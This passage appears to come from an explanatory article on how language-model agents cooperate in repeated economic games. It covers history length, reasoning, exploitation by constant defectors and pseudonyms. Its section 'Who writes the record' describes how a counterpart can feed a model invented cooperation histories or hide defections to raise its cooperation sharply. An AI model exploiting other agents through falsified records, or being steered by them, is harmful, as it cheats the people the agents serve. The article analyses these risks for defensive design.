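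In the condition without history, neither player could see past rounds, so the condition does not test one-sided monitoring. Neither player could learn the other's policy or punish a defection, and Liu and colleagues describe these rounds as effectively independent single-round games. The players weren't strictly stateless, though, because the prompt included the round number. Each player was also told that the other would see its move in later rounds. The results therefore suggest how a model without history chooses when told that its counterpart keeps records, but not how a real record-keeper would exploit it.

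That choice depended heavily on whether the model reasoned first. When the models had to answer immediately, they cooperated in 87 to 100 percent of rounds of the prisoner's dilemma without any history. Gemma cooperated in 99.9 percent of rounds when it answered immediately and in 2.7 percent when it reasoned first. A record-keeper could exploit the immediate answers in almost every round but would gain very little from the reasoned ones.

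### When more history hurts

Cooperation that rose with a few visible rounds often fell with longer histories. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92.1 percent of moves in the prisoner's dilemma with two visible rounds, 36.2 percent with five and 20.6 percent with 80. Liu and colleagues call this the memory curse and find it in 18 of the 28 combinations. The declines they count vary widely in size. Mistral's rate in the trust game fell only from 37.8 percent with two rounds to 34.8 percent with 80.

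Their explanation is that an occasional defection provokes retaliation, and a long history keeps both visible for many rounds. With a two-round window, both soon drop out of view, so forgiveness is automatic. The models' written reasoning fits this account. As histories grew, the models used fewer words about trust and mutual benefit, while their use of words about risk and betrayal hardly changed.

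Reasoning often made the decline worse. With 80 rounds visible in the trust game, Llama 3.3 cooperated in every round when it answered without reasoning and in 6.9 percent of rounds when it reasoned first. In the public goods game, however, Gemma contributed nothing at almost every history length when it answered without reasoning, but contributed about half the time when it reasoned with 80 rounds visible.

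Liu and colleagues also trained Mistral on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rose from 50.3 to 99.9 percent in that game and from 34.8 to 100 percent in the trust game, which it had not trained on. These results can't show whether the trained model still retaliates, because it played against copies of itself, and a model that always cooperates would score just as well. About 98 percent of the reasoning examples that passed the filter ended in cooperation, so a supplier should test such a model against a defector before using it.

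### Two rounds against eighty

Some of the experiments gave the players unequal memories. In the trust game, a player that saw two rounds played against a copy of itself that saw 80. The short-memory player cooperated more in all five models tested, by 10 to 28 percentage points. Llama 4 Scout cooperated in 32.3 percent of rounds with the short memory and 4.2 percent with the long one. But the short-memory player was always player 1, and the trust game's payoffs differ between the two roles, so the roles may account for part of the gap.

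In the public goods game, all players have the same choices and share the pool equally. When one short-memory copy of GPT-OSS-20B played with two long-memory copies, it contributed in 37.7 percent of rounds and they contributed in 5.0 percent, so it earned about 0.33 points less per round than each of them. The gap in contribution rates was 22 percentage points for Mistral, 5 for Gemma and almost zero for the two Llama models. The short-memory players could still see and respond to the latest moves, so a stateless player might do worse.

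Hishiki and colleagues found a much steeper decline among their hundred moving agents. The average cooperation rate was 90 percent with no past encounters in the prompt, 26 percent with one, 14 percent with two and 8 percent with three. Even the agents "without memory" could see each neighbour's latest move, which is enough to play tit-for-tat, so the experiment mainly shows what happens when a model sees more than that. The decline therefore need not contradict the jump in cooperation from no history to one round in the prisoner's dilemma.

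Other features of the simulation matter. Half the agents started as defectors, a random 3 percent of moves flipped, and agents could leave bad neighbours. When the experimenters left out the agents' personality scores, cooperation mostly survived.

### No history against a constant defector

A program that always defects in the prisoner's dilemma keeps no records, but it makes the same moves as a record-keeper facing a stateless model. In *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026), Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues had four models from OpenAI and Google play 20 rounds against such a program, with the same payoffs as the packaging game.

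Models that saw the history cooperated in the first round but almost stopped after a single defection, cooperating 4 percent of the time in the second round of the unaltered games. Models that saw neither the history nor their own earlier reflections cooperated half the time throughout. Against a constant defector, cooperating half the time earns 0.5 points a round, so these models earned about 10 points less than their security level over 20 rounds.

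The even split may be an average over very different models. Before the experimenters altered the history, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite cooperated in more than 40 percent of rounds across all conditions, while o4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash cooperated in less than 10 percent. A firm that deploys one of the more cooperative models without a record of past rounds is at much greater risk than the average suggests.

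### Who writes the record

A short record is useful only if it is accurate. If the supplier takes it from its own order book, the buyer cannot easily alter it. If the buyer provides the record, for example by pasting earlier correspondence into today's message, the buyer can invent cooperation or leave out defections.

False records of cooperation can greatly increase how often a model cooperates. In one trust-game test, Liu and colleagues kept the history at 80 rounds but replaced the oldest 78 with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Llama 3.3's cooperation rose from 6.9 to 97.4 percent, Llama 4 Scout's from 2.2 to 87.9 and Gemma's from 9.5 to 84.0. The effect was weaker for GPT-OSS-20B, which reached 36.3 percent, and for Mistral, which went from 34.8 to 45.4. When 40 of the 80 rounds were real, Scout's cooperation fell back to 11.6 percent. Both players received false records, so some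 of the increase reflects each responding to the other's renewed cooperation.

Deleting defections had much less effect. For the last six rounds, Monoli and colleagues removed the opponent's defections from some models' prompts, which left no record of that opponent's moves. Among models that had seen the history, cooperation then fell by 4 percentage points from its earlier average, compared with 10 points when the record was unaltered. Because cooperation fell more in the unaltered games, this comparison doesn't support Monoli and colleagues' conclusion that erasing the evidence deepens the collapse. The earlier average was also roughly 17 percent across all the models that saw the history, and about 7 points of that came from the first round, when every model cooperated.

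The models' own notes better explain the lack of recovery. In half the runs, each model wrote reflections, which the experimenters left in its later prompts. Across all runs with deleted defections, cooperation fell by 9.3 points with reflections and by 0.8 points without them. A note such as "this opponent always defects" is also a record, so a counterpart gains less from tampering with the log if the model keeps private notes.

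### When a missing record should count against the buyer

Signed receipts could stop a buyer from inventing payments, but the buyer could still withhold the unfavourable ones. Suppose a share h of defections never reaches the model, which treats a missing record as cooperation. The model then retaliates against a defection with probability (1 − h)(1 − g), and defecting doesn't pay if

(1 − h)(1 − g) ≥ 2/(3δ).

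If the buyer is patient and the model stops cooperating permanently after seeing a defection, the record can miss up to a third of defections and the threat of punishment still works. But a buyer that chooses what to show will hide every defection, which removes the threat. The model must then treat a missing receipt as a defection. Honest buyers can avoid the penalty by showing that they paid.

The supplier can be more generous when its own software loses records at random. In an additive game, the buyer's incentive to cooperate depends on the gap between the model's probability of cooperating after the buyer cooperates and its probability of cooperating after the buyer defects. If a share h of all records goes missing regardless of what the buyer did, tit-for-tat has a gap of 1 − h whether it treats missing records as cooperation or as defection. Treating them as cooperation gives the buyer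 the same incentive and doesn't punish honest buyers for the supplier's mistake. A missing record therefore needs to count against the buyer only if the buyer could have caused the loss.

### New names

A buyer can easily escape its record by opening a new account. If accounts are free and the model always cooperates with unknown buyers, the buyer can defect under a new name every day and earn 5 a round.

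Let n be the probability that the model cooperates with a buyer it has never seen. If a buyer defects and keeps its name, the model cooperates next with probability g. If the buyer changes its name, that probability is n. To deter defection, the model must keep both g and n at or below 1 − 2/(3δ), so it can cooperate on even a patient buyer's first order at most one time in three.

Under this rule, honest newcomers' expected payoff from the first order falls from 3 to 3n, a loss of at least 2/δ. At δ = 0.99 the loss is about 2 out of a total of 300, but at δ = 2/3 it is 3 out of 9. A fee of 2/δ for each new account would deter name changes equally well and waste less, because the supplier would receive the whole fee, whereas when the supplier defects against a cooperating newcomer, the buyer loses 3 and the supplier gains only 2.

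Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). When people can change names freely, newcomers, including honest ones, have to earn trust by accepting poor treatment at first. Friedman and Resnick also considered entry fees and names that each person can obtain only once. A supplier could approximate such names by tying accounts to company registration numbers.

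In the delegation game, only the supplier's name matters. A supplier gains 1 by cheating, and if it can return the next day under a new name, the buyer's threat to leave doesn't deter it. If the buyer makes every new supplier wait for one order before dealing with it, a supplier that changes names loses 2 in the next round. The supplier then has nothing to gain by cheating if 2δ ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1/2, compared with δ ≥ 1/3 when its name is fixed.

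Suppliers could also share their records, so that each new partner could see how a buyer had treated earlier ones. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models in such an arrangement, where players met new partners each round and saw those partners' past interactions. It compared this with repeated play between the same partners, binding contracts about payments, and a mediator that could act for the players. Without any of these arrangements, the models consistently defected in single-round dilemmas. Contracts and mediators produced the most cooperation, while cooperation from repeated play fell sharply when partners varied.

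Shared records also need more detail than a private one. If a buyer withheld payment from a supplier that had cheated it, a one-bit record would show the same entry as for an unprovoked defection. Tewolde and colleagues note that knowing whom a partner was dealing with, and how that player had behaved before, can help separate justified punishment from free-riding. The packaging supplier needs only one bit per buyer because it knows what its own model sent.
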